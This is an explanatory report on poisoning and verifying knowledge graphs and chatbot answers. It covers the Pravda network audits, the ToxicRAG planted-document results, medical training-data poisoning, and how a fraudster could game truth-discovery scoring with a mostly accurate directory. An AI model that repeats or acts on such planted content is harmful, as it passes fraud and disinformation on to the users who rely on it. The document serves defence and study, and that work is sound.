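Researchers disagree most about Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites in dozens of languages. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and Telegram posts, and Viginum, a French government agency, traced them to a web company in Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so some researchers suspect that it publishes its articles for AI systems. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* presents the network as a case of hostile actors manipulating chatbots.

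The main evidence for an effect on chatbots comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data about false claims to AI developers. In an audit published in March 2025, it tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Each chatbot received each claim in three forms: a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the claim, and nearly half rejected it. In 56 answers (12%), the chatbot linked to one of the network's pages.

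In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They questioned four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the Pravda network's sites, usually with a note that the source was unverified or disputed. The references tended to appear in answers about narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. On this view, chatbots cite Pravda because they find little else, and flooding the web has not changed what they say about well-covered subjects.

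The two studies' findings are closer than their headline figures. NewsGuard tested only claims the network was known to have spread, and two-thirds of its prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false answer, so a high rate of repetition is unsurprising. A chatbot could also have picked up many of those claims directly from Russian state media. Links are better evidence of where an answer came from, and the studies found links to the network in 12% and 8% of answers. Neither study could establish what the models had learned in training.

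I find the explanation based on gaps more convincing for the links, but the network can still do harm, because a publisher that produces thousands of articles a day will fill many gaps whether or not it aims at them. The two explanations call for somewhat different remedies. If gaps are the cause, chatbots should say more often that they have found no reliable source, and blocking a list of known sites will work only until other unreliable sites fill the same gaps.

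Local politics has many such gaps. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers found a coordinated network of fake local news sites across 14 US states. The researchers believe the network is meant to sway elections through AI crawlers and chatbots.

The Pravda network could also reach stored graphs through Wikipedia. In March 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and CheckFirst, a Finnish company, reported that Wikipedia pages in 44 languages contained nearly 2,000 links to the network's sites. A sentence supported by one of these links may become a triple, and a supplier that treats Wikipedia as a trusted source would not see that the claim began with Pravda.

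### Vandalism in fact panels

On 31 May 2018, days before California's primary elections, Vice News reported that Google's knowledge panel for the California Republican Party listed Nazism among the party's ideologies. The word appeared in a labelled field alongside the party's genuine positions, with nothing to distinguish it from them. Google attributed the error to vandalism on Wikipedia and said it had appeared only briefly. The company said its systems normally caught such edits before they affected search results. That November, Apple's Siri answered questions about Donald Trump with an obscene picture that a vandal had added to his Wikipedia article.

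A knowledge panel can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with its sources. In 2021 an engineer named Hristo Georgiev discovered that Google was showing his photograph beside Wikipedia text about a Bulgarian murderer of the same name. The photograph and the text were both genuine, but the software had matched them to the same person, so checking either source would not have revealed the error.

Unlike most vandals, a phone fraudster wants to go unnoticed. If Tarnbeck's false number were in a commercial graph, the first person to discover the fraud might be a customer who had already paid the wrong company and would have no reason to suspect a database. The lack of recorded frauds in such graphs is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

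It can also be hard to tell which kind of system failed. Google's AI Overviews use both web search and the Knowledge Graph, so a wrong number with no cited page could have come from either. In the Dark Sourcery cases, the answers relied on pages the researchers could examine, which suggests the false information came through web search.

But a supplier's crawler can copy those pages too. Going by the recorded cases, Tarnbeck's supplier is more likely to come across a fake support document on a real university's website than a carefully timed edit or a lapsed directory like Drainlist. Checking domain registrations would not catch the fake document. If the supplier has approved university sites as a group, it should at least exclude the areas where outsiders can upload files, and it should not accept a company's phone number from a site unconnected to the company.

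## Recording where each fact came from

Tarnbeck's supplier can refuse a phone number from an unconnected university site only if it has recorded where the number came from. This is easy to record during the crawl but may be hard to reconstruct later. For *RQSS*, a 2024 study of Wikidata's references, researchers tried to work out from public edit histories whether a person or a bot had last edited the references in 9.2 million items connected with genes. After three attempts and more than 90 days of processing, they had no result.

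### The record for one triple

The provenance of a fact is the record of where it came from, when someone collected it and what happened to it afterwards. Suppose the supplier's fusion rule keeps the most recently crawled value, so Drainlist's false number replaced the true one on 6 April. An auditor would need the number's provenance to trace that change.

| What to record | Entry for Drainlist's number | What an auditor can do with it |
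|---|---|---|
| Page address | drainlist.example/tarnbeck-pumps | Find everything else taken from the site |
| Time of collection | 6 April 2026, 03:12 UTC | Compare it with the domain's registration date, 2 April |
| Hash of the saved copy | Begins 7b1e 90c4 | Check that the copy hasn't changed |
| Passage used | "Customer service: 0808 157 0977", characters 1,184 to 1,214 | See whether the software read the page correctly |
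| Extractor version | Contact extractor 4.2 | Find other triples with the same fault, if there was one |
| Linking decision | "Tarnbeck Pumps" matched to company 4471 on name and address | Undo a wrong match |
| Fusion decision | Replaced 0808 157 0142, given by three sources, because this value was newer | Restore the old value and review the rule |
| Later changes | Withdrawn on 21 April after Tarnbeck complained | Identify the customers who received the false number |

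In this case, the extraction and linking were correct, and the error came from the fusion rule. Without the record, the supplier might have spent days testing its extractor.

The supplier should keep a similar record for values that fusion rejects. If fusion had chosen the true number, Drainlist's entry would still be a reason to look at the site. For a fact that software inferred from other facts, the record needs the rule and the triples used, because there is no passage to quote.

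Finding the passage is harder when a language model does the extraction, because the model may state a fact in words that the page doesn't use. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) describes a system that has the model quote the words behind each part of a triple. An ordinary program then finds the quotations in the source text and stores their exact positions. For example, the model can produce (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese) from a sentence that calls him "a Lebanese film director". The sentence doesn't contain the word "nationality", but a reader can use the quotation to judge the model's inference. When two passages yield the same triple, the system keeps a separate record for each. It can also trace an answer back to its source passages.

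The most useful thing to keep for the linking decision is the name as it appeared on the page. Wikidata has fields for this, "subject named as" and "object named as", which *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) lists among those that carry provenance information. If Tarnbeck's supplier had stored only "company 4471", nobody could tell later that one directory had written "Tarnbeck Pump Co."

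### Attaching the record to the triple

The usual vocabulary for such records is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published in 2013. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes its web version, PROV-O, as the most widely adopted model. PROV divides the world into entities (such as a saved page or a triple), activities (such as a crawl) and agents (the people, organizations or programs responsible). Part of the Drainlist record would look like this, in simplified form:

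```
false triple      wasDerivedFrom      saved Drainlist page
false triple      wasGeneratedBy      extraction run, 6 April
extraction run    used                saved Drainlist page
extraction run    wasAssociatedWith   the supplier
```

PROV only standardizes the wording, so that one company's software can read another's records. Anyone can write a false record in perfectly valid PROV.

The main burden is the number of records. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) calls provenance for every triple precise but computationally demanding, and instead records it only for each entity in a graph of factory data. For Tarnbeck, an entity-level record would list the four pages behind company 4471 without showing which of them supplied the phone number. Diffbot's standard company record also doesn't show which page supplied which fact.

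If each fact in a graph of 250 billion had three origins, recording them all would take 750 billion records. At 300 bytes each, those records would fill roughly 225 terabytes. A large supplier could afford the disks, but keeping the records searchable while rebuilding the graph every few days would probably cost much more. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for high-risk fields, such as phone numbers and bank details, and entity-level records for the rest.

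RDF, the W3C's standard format for triples, offers several ways to tie a record to a triple. One is the named graph, a group of triples with its own identifier. If Drainlist's page yields twelve triples, the supplier can put them in one named graph and attach the address, time and hash to that graph once. Bizer and Cyganiak, in *RDF 1.2 TriG*, define a text format for saving such groups. Named graphs reduce repetition when many triples share a source. They become clumsy when every triple has its own passage and linking decision, because each triple then needs its own graph.

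RDF 1.2, a new version of the standard, makes it easier to write a statement about a statement:

`<< :Tarnbeck :phone "0808 157 0977" >> :accordingTo :Drainlist .`

This line records what Drainlist claims without adding the number to the graph as a fact, so it is suitable for rejected values. A similar notation does add the fact. For example, the documentation for RDF4J, a software library for RDF, gives `ex:bob foaf:age 23 {| ex:certainty 0.9 |}`, which states Bob's age and attaches a certainty score to it. A supplier that used this notation for rejected phone numbers would put them all back into the graph.

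Older methods are bulkier. One creates a new relation for each fact, such as "worksFor_123", and attaches the source to that relation. OpenLink Software's *Introducing RDF 1.2 Support in Virtuoso* warns that a large dataset may end up with millions of relations that are each used only once. OpenLink is promoting its own database there, but the warning is hard to dispute because the method adds a relation for every fact.

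RDF 1.2 is not yet a finished standard. The W3C published *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) as a candidate on 7 April. According to CADE's *W3C calls for implementations of updated RDF 1.2 data standards*, a specification at this stage is technically complete but still needs testing in real software. RDF4J and OpenLink's Virtuoso already support RDF 1.2. A customer whose database doesn't may be unable to load the file, or may lose the sources when converting it.

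A reference in Wikidata is a small record with fields such as "reference URL", "stated in" and "retrieved" (the date someone looked at the source). Many statements can share one reference. Schuster, Anjomshoaa and Polleres, in *Assessing the Reliability and Scientific Rigor of References in Wikidata*, counted about 65 million reference URLs in September 2022. Editors can add a quotation or a link to an archived copy, but a reference with only an address and a date leads only to the current version of the page.

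A nanopublication packages one small claim with its provenance and a record of who published the package and when. Its web address normally includes a hash of the contents, so a changed claim can't keep the old address. The publisher usually signs it. Researchers use nanopublications mainly for scientific findings, where somebody may want to cite one claim from a paper. They suit claims that stay the same once published. They are cumbersome for facts like a company's phone number, because every change would need a new package and a link from the old one.

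*Knowledge Graph Re-engineering Along the Ontological Continuum (extended version)* (2026) compares ten knowledge graphs and finds that Wikidata, nanopublications and UniProt (a protein database) record sources for individual triples. DBpedia records its sources only at a coarser level, so anyone tracing a single DBpedia fact may have to search the edit history of the Wikipedia article it came from.

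### What saved copies, hashes and signatures prove

An auditor who can't see a page as it was when crawled has to take the supplier's word for all of these records. Crawlers usually save pages in a web archive (WARC) file, which stores the crawler's request, the server's reply and the time. A WARC file of Drainlist's page would contain the false number even if the fraudster removed it the next day. If a compressed page takes 50 kilobytes, a million pages fill 50 gigabytes, which costs little to store. Repeated crawls take more space, although the supplier doesn't have to save a page again if its hash hasn't changed. The archive will also contain any personal data on the pages, which the supplier has to protect and sometimes delete.

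A supplier can't rely on websites to provide the date their pages last changed. In *RQSS*'s random samples of Wikidata references, about 96% of the links returned no such date.

The hash of the saved copy shows whether the copy has changed since the hash was computed, but not what the page said before then. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and allied agencies, points out that web-crawled data have no original curated version to hash. A hash also proves little if only the supplier holds it, because a supplier that wanted to hide an extraction mistake could edit the saved page and replace the old hash with a new one. The retailer can prevent this by computing the hashes at delivery and storing them itself.

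A digital signature also identifies who signed a record. The supplier signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. If the retailer later complains about 0808 157 0977, the supplier can't plausibly deny having delivered it, unless someone stole the key. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having whoever revises it sign the revision. For Tarnbeck's record, the employee who withdrew the number on 21 April would sign the withdrawal. But a signature doesn't show that the number is correct, and in April the supplier signed a false one in good faith.

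Signatures don't stop a supplier from quietly dropping an embarrassing record. An append-only log makes that detectable by building each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

`hash 3 = hash(entry 3 + hash 2)`

Deleting or altering entry 2 changes hash 2 and every hash after it. The supplier could still recompute the whole chain, so customers need to save the latest signed hash from time to time and compare it with other customers' copies. Otherwise the supplier could show each customer a different log. Many logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so that a customer needs only about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte, to confirm that a log of a billion records contains a particular one.

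The guidance recommends a signed, append-only record of data changes but notes that an organization may need to delete older material. A supplier can do both by putting only hashes of the pages in the log and keeping the pages elsewhere. After the supplier deletes a page, the log still shows that a page with that hash existed.

The time of collection needs separate evidence, because the supplier could set its clock to any date. An outside timestamping service can sign the copy's hash together with the current time. This proves that the copy existed by then, so the supplier can't backdate a copy made later.

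### Proving what a website sent

None of these methods proves that the saved page came from Drainlist. The supplier could have made up the page before computing the hash. Its crawler used an encrypted connection, and the site identified itself with a certificate at the start, but a record of that connection wouldn't prove to an outsider what the site sent. The crawler and the website share the same secret keys once the connection is set up, so the crawler could have forged the website's messages.

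TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, addresses this by adding a third party, called a notary. The crawler and the notary each hold part of the keys and carry out the encryption together, while the website handles the connection as it would any visitor's. The crawler must commit to the encrypted reply before it has enough of the key to forge one. The notary then signs a statement about the session, usually without seeing the page's text. The supplier can later reveal only the lines with the phone number.

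A supplier that ran its own notary could forge any proof, so the retailer should choose the notary or act as one. The joint encryption also takes far more time and data than an ordinary visit. In related schemes, often sold as "zkTLS", a relay between the crawler and the website attests to the encrypted traffic, which is faster but requires trusting the relay. TLSNotary's software was still at the alpha stage in 2025. In 2026 a buyer might reasonably ask for such proofs for a few disputed facts, but not for millions of pages.

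A website can also sign its own pages, which is simpler and needs no notary, but few sites have a reason to. Most suppliers would do better to ask an independent web archive to save important pages on the day of the crawl. The archive has no stake in any dispute, though its copy isn't mathematical proof.

Content credentials are signed details attached to a file, showing who made it and how it has been edited. An industry group called C2PA maintains the standard. By 2025, Adobe's software and some cameras and phones could attach credentials, mostly to pictures and video. They may help a supplier that collects product photographs, but they are much less useful for a phone number in the text of a directory page. Many websites also strip credentials from files that users upload. According to the NSA guidance, credentials alone don't show whether content is true.

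The same limit applies to TLSNotary. If the supplier had used it on 6 April, it would have had strong proof, but only that drainlist.example sent out the fraudster's number.

### How the trail gets lost

A fact can lose its source each time one database copies from another. Suppose the encyclopedia article about Tarnbeck cites the company's contact page. An openly edited database imports the number and names only the encyclopedia as its source. The supplier then loads a compact copy of the database without references, and its record names only the database. Each step is normal practice, but the supplier's record no longer shows that the number came from the contact page.

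Wikidata contains many references of this kind. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) found one that lists only the Cebuano Wikipedia, an edition written largely by a bot, as the source of the data. It was used for more than 700,000 statements in a sample of a fifth of Wikidata. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how richly Wikidata describes an item, does not count references marked "imported from Wikimedia project", because they conflict with Wikidata's sourcing policy. A supplier could apply the same rule to its own sources with little effort.

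Merging records causes a different problem, because a mistaken merge can be hard to undo. Suppose the supplier combines two entries for Tarnbeck and pools their lists of sources. If one entry turns out to belong to a different company, the pooled list doesn't show which facts to move back. The supplier can avoid this by recording the merge as a reversible step and keeping both original entries intact.

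Some references name a source but no page. Amaral and colleagues found that 90% of references with a direct link supported their statement, but only 26% of those that named a source without a link or record number did. For the latter, the researchers had to choose a web address themselves, often one for the source as a whole. The fact may have been elsewhere on the site, so the unsupported statements were not necessarily wrong. An auditor would have the same difficulty, and a supplier that gives "Drainlist" as its source without a page leaves the customer to search for the fact.

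Links also stop working. *RQSS* reports that about 97.5% of the links in its random samples of Wikidata references still worked, compared with 87.5% of the links in music references. A single broken link can affect thousands of references. Of the five links that Amaral and colleagues found in the most references, three returned errors, including the most widely shared, which appeared in about 6,300 references.

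A link may still work after the text it leads to has changed. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites earlier research on scholarly articles in which a fifth of web references had suffered "reference rot" and more than 75% led to content that had changed since the citation. The second figure overstates the harm, because a changed page may still contain the cited fact. It also dates from 2016, but there is no obvious reason to expect business directories to change less than the pages scholars cite.

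Since 2015, Wikipedia has used bots to archive linked pages and replace dead links with archived copies. However, according to *MegaWika 2* (2025), technical barriers keep the bots from saving some pages, and the bot that archives sources in advance checks only new edits. An old link in a rarely edited article may therefore have no archived copy. A supplier that intends to rely on a cited page should save that page while crawling Wikipedia.

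### How often references are missing or don't support the fact

*RQSS* used a copy of Wikidata from January 2022. In its random samples, 76% to 77% of statements had at least one reference, but fewer than 1% of the referenced statements had more than one. The share with a reference was 65% for genes, 50% for music and 27% for ships. Bots add references in bulk to statements about scientific articles, which raises Wikidata's average a lot. An average for the whole database can therefore badly mislead a customer interested in one subject.

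A reference doesn't always contain the fact it is cited for. Amaral and colleagues checked 2,310 Wikidata references, 385 in each of six languages. Where the source returned structured data, a script compared it with the statement. For most of the others, five paid workers judged whether the page contained the subject, the relation and the object. About 92% of the references passed, and 67% came from sources that counted as authoritative under Wikipedia's rules. That share was 91% for English and 95% for Dutch but only 52% for Japanese, partly because so many Japanese references pointed to Wikipedia. The overall figures don't describe Wikidata as a whole, because the sample gave each language equal weight and English sources dominate Wikidata.

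Multiplying 77% by 92% gives about 71%, so perhaps seven in ten Wikidata statements had a reference that supported them. This estimate is rough because the two studies used data from different years, and because Amaral and colleagues sampled references rather than statements, and a reference can support anywhere from one statement to a million.

More recent figures for the whole of Wikidata are hard to find. In 2026 Wikimedia Deutschland began work on a monthly measure of missing references, starting with data from May. The public task, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reference Completeness of Wikidata's Data*, contains no results. The measure will count references only on the kinds of statement that require them, so its figure won't be directly comparable with the 77%. It also won't show whether the references support the facts.

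In Wikipedia biographies, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of the main-text claims they checked had no support in the cited sources that were publicly accessible (*How Grounded is Wikipedia?*). A 2025 version of the study, which covered 1,500 articles and about 100,000 main-text claims, put the figure at 27%. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the evidence may be in a book or behind a paywall. The gap between this result and Amaral and colleagues' 92% is also smaller than it looks, because a Wikidata statement is a single triple, often with a link to a database entry that contains the same value, whereas a sentence in a biography may need several pieces of evidence.

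The opening paragraphs of the articles were harder to trace. About 22% of their claims had no support in the rest of the article. In the 2025 version, more than 80% of the opening claims could not be traced directly through the main text to an accessible source. Extraction software that takes a fact from an opening paragraph and copies the nearest citation will therefore often credit a page that doesn't contain the fact. The supplier should give the exact version of the article it read as the source, and list the citation separately until someone has found the fact on the cited page.

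## Checking whether a single fact is true

The supplier's record for Drainlist's number was accurate in every field, but the number was still false. Anyone checking the number therefore has to do more than trace its source.

### From the cited passage to a decision

The check has five steps.

1. Open the passage in the copy that the crawler saved, then compare it with the live page.
2. Test whether the passage supports the triple. It has to be about the same company, give the same kind of number and still apply today.
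3. Find the original source, meaning whoever first published the fact or has the authority to decide it.
4. Look for confirmation from someone who didn't get the fact from that source or from a copy of it.
5. Accept the fact, reject it or leave it open, and note the reason and the date.

Many checks can stop at the second step. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) reports that extraction software introduces far more mistakes than the pages themselves contain. When the passage doesn't support the triple, the supplier should repair the extractor.

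A company is the original source for its phone number, because it decides which number its customers should call. The checker should reach Tarnbeck's site through a web address recorded before the dispute, in case the fraudster has also built a fake site. Calling 0808 157 0977 to ask whether it's genuine would be a mistake, since the fraudster would say yes. Independent confirmation matters much more for facts that nobody has the authority to decide, such as whether a drug treats a disease.

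A strict checker will leave many facts undecided, which is often the right result. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested software that answers a question only if exactly one answer follows from the facts in a graph. It answered 18% of the questions in one public test set, and 90% of those answers were right. In a harder set, it answered 5% of the questions, and 96% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 questions from the first set, it would get about 162 right and 18 wrong, and leave 820 unanswered.

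### Five pages against two

Suppose four small directories copy Drainlist's page before anyone complains, and Tarnbeck's own site is offline. The checker finds five pages with the false number, ending in 0977, and two with the true one, ending in 0142, so a simple vote picks the false number.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a 2009 paper, worked out how much each page should count. Say that every source is right 80% of the time and that there are ten possible false numbers, all equally likely. If 0142 is the true number, a source gives it with a probability of 0.8. If it is one of the false ones, a source gives it with a probability of 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.02. The first probability is 40 times the second, so each independent source multiplies the odds in favour of its number by 40. For a source with accuracy A and n possible false values, the general rule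 is:

`weight = n × A ÷ (1 − A)`

The weights of independent sources multiply, so a number given by two sources has a weight of 1,600 and a number given by five has a weight of 102,400,000. Each of the nine numbers that no page gives has a weight of 1. A number's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all the numbers.

| How the pages got their numbers | Weight of the false number | Weight of the true number | Probability of the true number |
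|---|---|---|---|
| All seven independently | 102,400,000 | 1,600 | Under 0.002% |
| The five false ones from a single page | 40 | 1,600 | 97% |
| The five false ones from a single page, and one true one from the other | 40 | 40 | 45% |

The checker sees the same evidence in all three cases. In the second, 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 40 + 9) is about 0.97, which strongly favors the true number. The last row shows why the checker should look for copies among all the pages, not only the ones it already distrusts. If the large directory took Tarnbeck's number from the encyclopedia, the true number also has only one source, and the checker should leave the matter open until Tarnbeck's site is back.

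Even then, the checker shouldn't simply count the site as another vote. At 99% accuracy the site would have a weight of 990, but if the checker still treated the five false pages as independent, the true number's probability would rise only to about 1.5%. When a company decides a fact itself, its own site should override the count, unless there are signs that someone has broken into it.

The assumption of ten equally likely false numbers is also crude. There are millions of possible phone numbers, which makes agreement between independent sources even more convincing. But some false numbers are more likely than others. Two directories that never copied each other may both list Tarnbeck's old number because it was correct when they recorded it years ago.

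### How software recognizes a copy

Few directories disclose copying, so the software has to infer it from what they publish. A rare mistake shared by two sites is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct number, because the sites probably didn't make the mistake separately but may each have got the correct number from Tarnbeck.

Dong and colleagues expressed this idea as odds in a 2009 paper. With the 80% accuracy and ten false values used above, and copiers that copy 80% of their entries, each shared false value multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. Each shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by five. The paper's experiments start from a 20% chance that any two sources are connected, or odds of one to four.

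Suppose Drainlist and another directory agree on the phone numbers of 12 companies and disagree on one. If all 12 shared numbers are correct, the probability of copying is about 31%. If two of them are wrong, the probability is 99.8%.

This test requires knowing which values are false, which is what the software is trying to find out. The software therefore works in rounds, estimating which sources copied from which, choosing the most likely values, and repeating both steps until the results stop changing. It has to account for copying starting in the first round, because otherwise it may immediately accept a widely copied falsehood as true, and the sources that copied it will look accurate.

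The method still gives copies some weight, since a copier may check some entries or add its own. Under the same settings, the five pages with the false number count as about one and a quarter sources, and the true number's probability falls from 97% to 94%.

The researchers tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. The simple vote got 71% of the author lists right. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, also allowing for each shop's accuracy raised it to 87%, and treating similar author lists as partial agreement raised it to 89%. The shops that others copied most were not especially reliable, with an average accuracy of 75%.

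This evidence is good for sources that overlap a lot, but of roughly 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. A newly planted page about Tarnbeck may share no other facts with any source, so the software would have nothing to compare. A person could still notice that two pages have the same wording or the same misspelled street name.

### Knowledge Vault and Knowledge-Based Trust

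Google researchers later took on the same problem with facts from across the web. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) described a graph of 1.6 billion candidate triples, of which 271 million had an estimated probability of being true above 90%. Each estimate combined evidence from web pages with how well the triple fitted what was already in Freebase. For example, two web pages suggested only indirectly that the ice-hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the extraction software gave this a probability of 14%. Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison, which raised the probability to 61%.

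Background knowledge of this kind helps with facts that follow patterns, but not with the last four digits of a phone number. It also gives the same boost to a falsehood that an attacker has made plausible. And it made the system look better than it was, because the researchers mostly judged triples by whether they agreed with Freebase. By that standard, the system would rank a random true triple above a random false one 96% of the time. When people judged a sample of triples instead, the figure was 87%.

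Knowledge Vault dealt with copying by counting each domain once. A thousand pages on one blog would count as one source, but Drainlist and the four sites that copied it would still count as five. The paper describes related sources as a remaining problem.

The paper on Knowledge-Based Trust, published the next year, illustrates how its model distinguishes a website's mistakes from those of the programs that read it. Five extraction programs read eight pages for Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give the USA, two give Kenya and two give no nationality. Some of the programs misread pages, so together they return each country 12 times. Three of the programs largely agree with one another, so the model can break the tie by attributing many of the "Kenya" results to errors by the other two.

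Dong and colleagues applied this model to 2.8 billion triples and scored 119 million pages for accuracy. They then examined 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. The scores were more informative than popularity. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

The method's treatment of small pages is a weakness for defenders. More than a billion pages yielded only one triple each, which is too little to judge a page by, so the software pools each of them with other pages from the same site. A fake support document on a university's website would therefore get most of its score from the university's genuine pages. The Dark Sourcery attackers chose sites of this kind.

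### Earning a good score and spending it

An attacker can also create a new source and build up a good score for it. Suppose a fraudster sets up a directory with 9,999 correct phone numbers, copied from companies' own sites, and one false number for Tarnbeck. The directory is 99.99% accurate, so the formula gives it a weight of 99,990. Two ordinary sources with the true number have a combined weight of 1,600, so the formula gives the false number about a 98% probability of being correct.

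The correct entries don't even have to be informative. Dong and colleagues examined 100 high-scoring websites by hand and found that 12 had too few nontrivial facts. They describe a site about Hindi films that might score well mostly for stating that the films are in Hindi. A fraudster could save time by buying a site that already has a good record, as happened with Drainlist.

Dong and colleagues (2009) simulated such attacks by setting groups of false sources against 25 ordinary ones, only five of which were independent.

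| False sources | Facts to change | False sources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everything from one leader | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| Copy 80% from a leader that is right about everything else | 1 | 4 |
| The same | 5 | More than 700 |
| Copy half from a leader that is often wrong | 1 | 6 |
| The same | 50 | No more than 100 |

Crude copying fails because the software detects it. A few mostly accurate sources can change one fact, but if they share five false values, the software flags them as suspicious. The paper concludes that its models prevent falsification in most cases. That is too reassuring for Tarnbeck, because a phone fraudster needs to change only one fact. The last row also shows that sources that differ enough from one another can pass as independent even when they change many facts.

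A supplier can limit the influence of high-scoring sites by capping their scores. If no site could score above 95%, the fraudster's directory would have a weight of 190, and the two ordinary sources would give the true number a probability of about 89%. The supplier should also score sites separately for each kind of fact, so that a film site's accuracy about films doesn't add weight to the phone numbers it lists, and discard a site's scores when its domain changes hands. A cap also weakens official sources, which is another reason to handle those outside the vote.

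### When a database confirms itself

False stories spread from site to site long before chatbots. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues cite a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines. A knowledge graph can make the problem worse by becoming another source that sites copy. In circular confirmation, a fact from the graph appears on new web pages, and someone later cites those pages as evidence that the graph is right.

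Suppose a price-comparison site buys the supplier's feed and publishes the false phone number for Tarnbeck on 8 April. A week later, a language model copies the number from that site into a buying guide for another site. The supplier withdraws the number on 21 April, after Tarnbeck complains. In May, the supplier's crawler finds 0808 157 0977 still in the buying guide, and the number returns to the graph with what looks like a new source.

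Machine-written text makes this loop harder to recognize. A directory that copies an entry usually keeps the wording, but a language model can write the same number into a hundred differently worded guides and may leave out its source. There seems to be no published measurement of how often this happens in commercial graphs, although each step is ordinary practice.

Comparing dates is the most useful defence. If a page first gave the number after the graph did, it can't confirm the number unless its author had another source. The supplier should compare the earliest saved copy of each page with the date the number entered the feed. It should also keep a record of withdrawn values, so that it doesn't restore one just because a new page repeats it. A real change of number will also appear only on new pages, but those should be traceable to an announcement by Tarnbeck.

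A page's claim that several sources agree is no better evidence than agreement between copies. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues found that a single planted document claiming that several authorities agreed produced the attacker's answer in 61% to 91% of tests, depending on the questions and the model.

### Language models as fact checkers

Reading pages and tracing copies takes a person several minutes per fact, so suppliers would like a language model to do it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) reports tests of this approach on 13,530 facts from three existing collections. The tests used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. In one test, the models judged each fact from memory, and in another they judged it using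 web pages. In a third, the four open models voted and another model settled ties.

None of these methods was stable or reliable enough for real use, according to the paper. Web evidence helped only in some cases and required far more resources. Voting didn't consistently beat the best single model, which is unsurprising because models trained on much of the same text can share misconceptions. If four models learned a false fact from one website, their agreement is no more independent confirmation than agreement between Drainlist and its copiers.

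An overall error rate can be misleading because the three collections contain such different shares of true facts. The table compares two imaginary checkers, one that calls every fact true and one that correctly judges 90% of true facts and 90% of false ones.

| Collection | Facts | Share that are true | Error rate if the checker always answers "true" | Share of the 90% checker's alarms that are right |
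|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 2,800 | 54% | 46% | 88% |
| DBpedia sample | 9,344 | 85% | 15% | 61% |
| YAGO sample | 1,386 | 99% | 1% | 8% |

On the YAGO facts, the useless checker makes fewer mistakes than the useful one. Shami and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the models separately on true and false facts, and a buyer should ask a supplier for both scores. A larger share of the checker's alarms will be false when the feed contains fewer errors, so someone has to review the flagged facts before deleting any.

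The benchmark is a limited guide to poisoning. The false facts in FactBench were made by systematically altering true ones, without any supporting pages from an attacker. The benchmark also counts a fact as true if an old copy of the graph supports it, so a model could be marked wrong for an answer that reflects a later change. Much stronger models than these were available by late 2026 and would probably do better. But even a very strong model is unlikely to have memorized a small pump company's phone number, and if it searches the web, it may find the fraudster's pages.

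Collecting the web pages for one fact also took about six minutes on average, so a million facts would take a single machine more than 11 years. The researchers excluded the graph's own sources, such as Wikipedia for facts from DBpedia, to avoid checking facts against the sources they came from. Any supplier could sensibly adopt this rule, though it won't exclude pages on other sites that took their facts from Wikipedia without credit.

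*Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact checking with language models, helps explain the uneven results. It reports that models still struggle when evidence conflicts or is insufficient, and that irrelevant search results can make them less accurate. A successful attack on Tarnbeck's number would produce conflicting evidence.

A language model is better suited to the second step of the check, deciding whether one short passage supports one triple. It needs only the passage to answer, and a person can verify its reasoning in seconds. The model can also list the pages that give each number and when they first did so. A person should still decide which page to trust when a wrong answer could cost someone money or harm their health. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, also consider language models too unreliable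 to estimate a whole graph's accuracy directly, and instead use their verdicts to help organize the sampling.

### When the graph is the checker

Some researchers check language models against a graph instead. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. They replaced one in every 100,000 tokens (0.001%) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely than clean models to make harmful medical errors, but did just as well on the standard medical tests.

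The researchers then screened the models' answers against biomedical knowledge graphs. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one in five alarms was false. The screen is a useful second check, particularly since the ordinary tests had failed, but it depends on the graphs being right.

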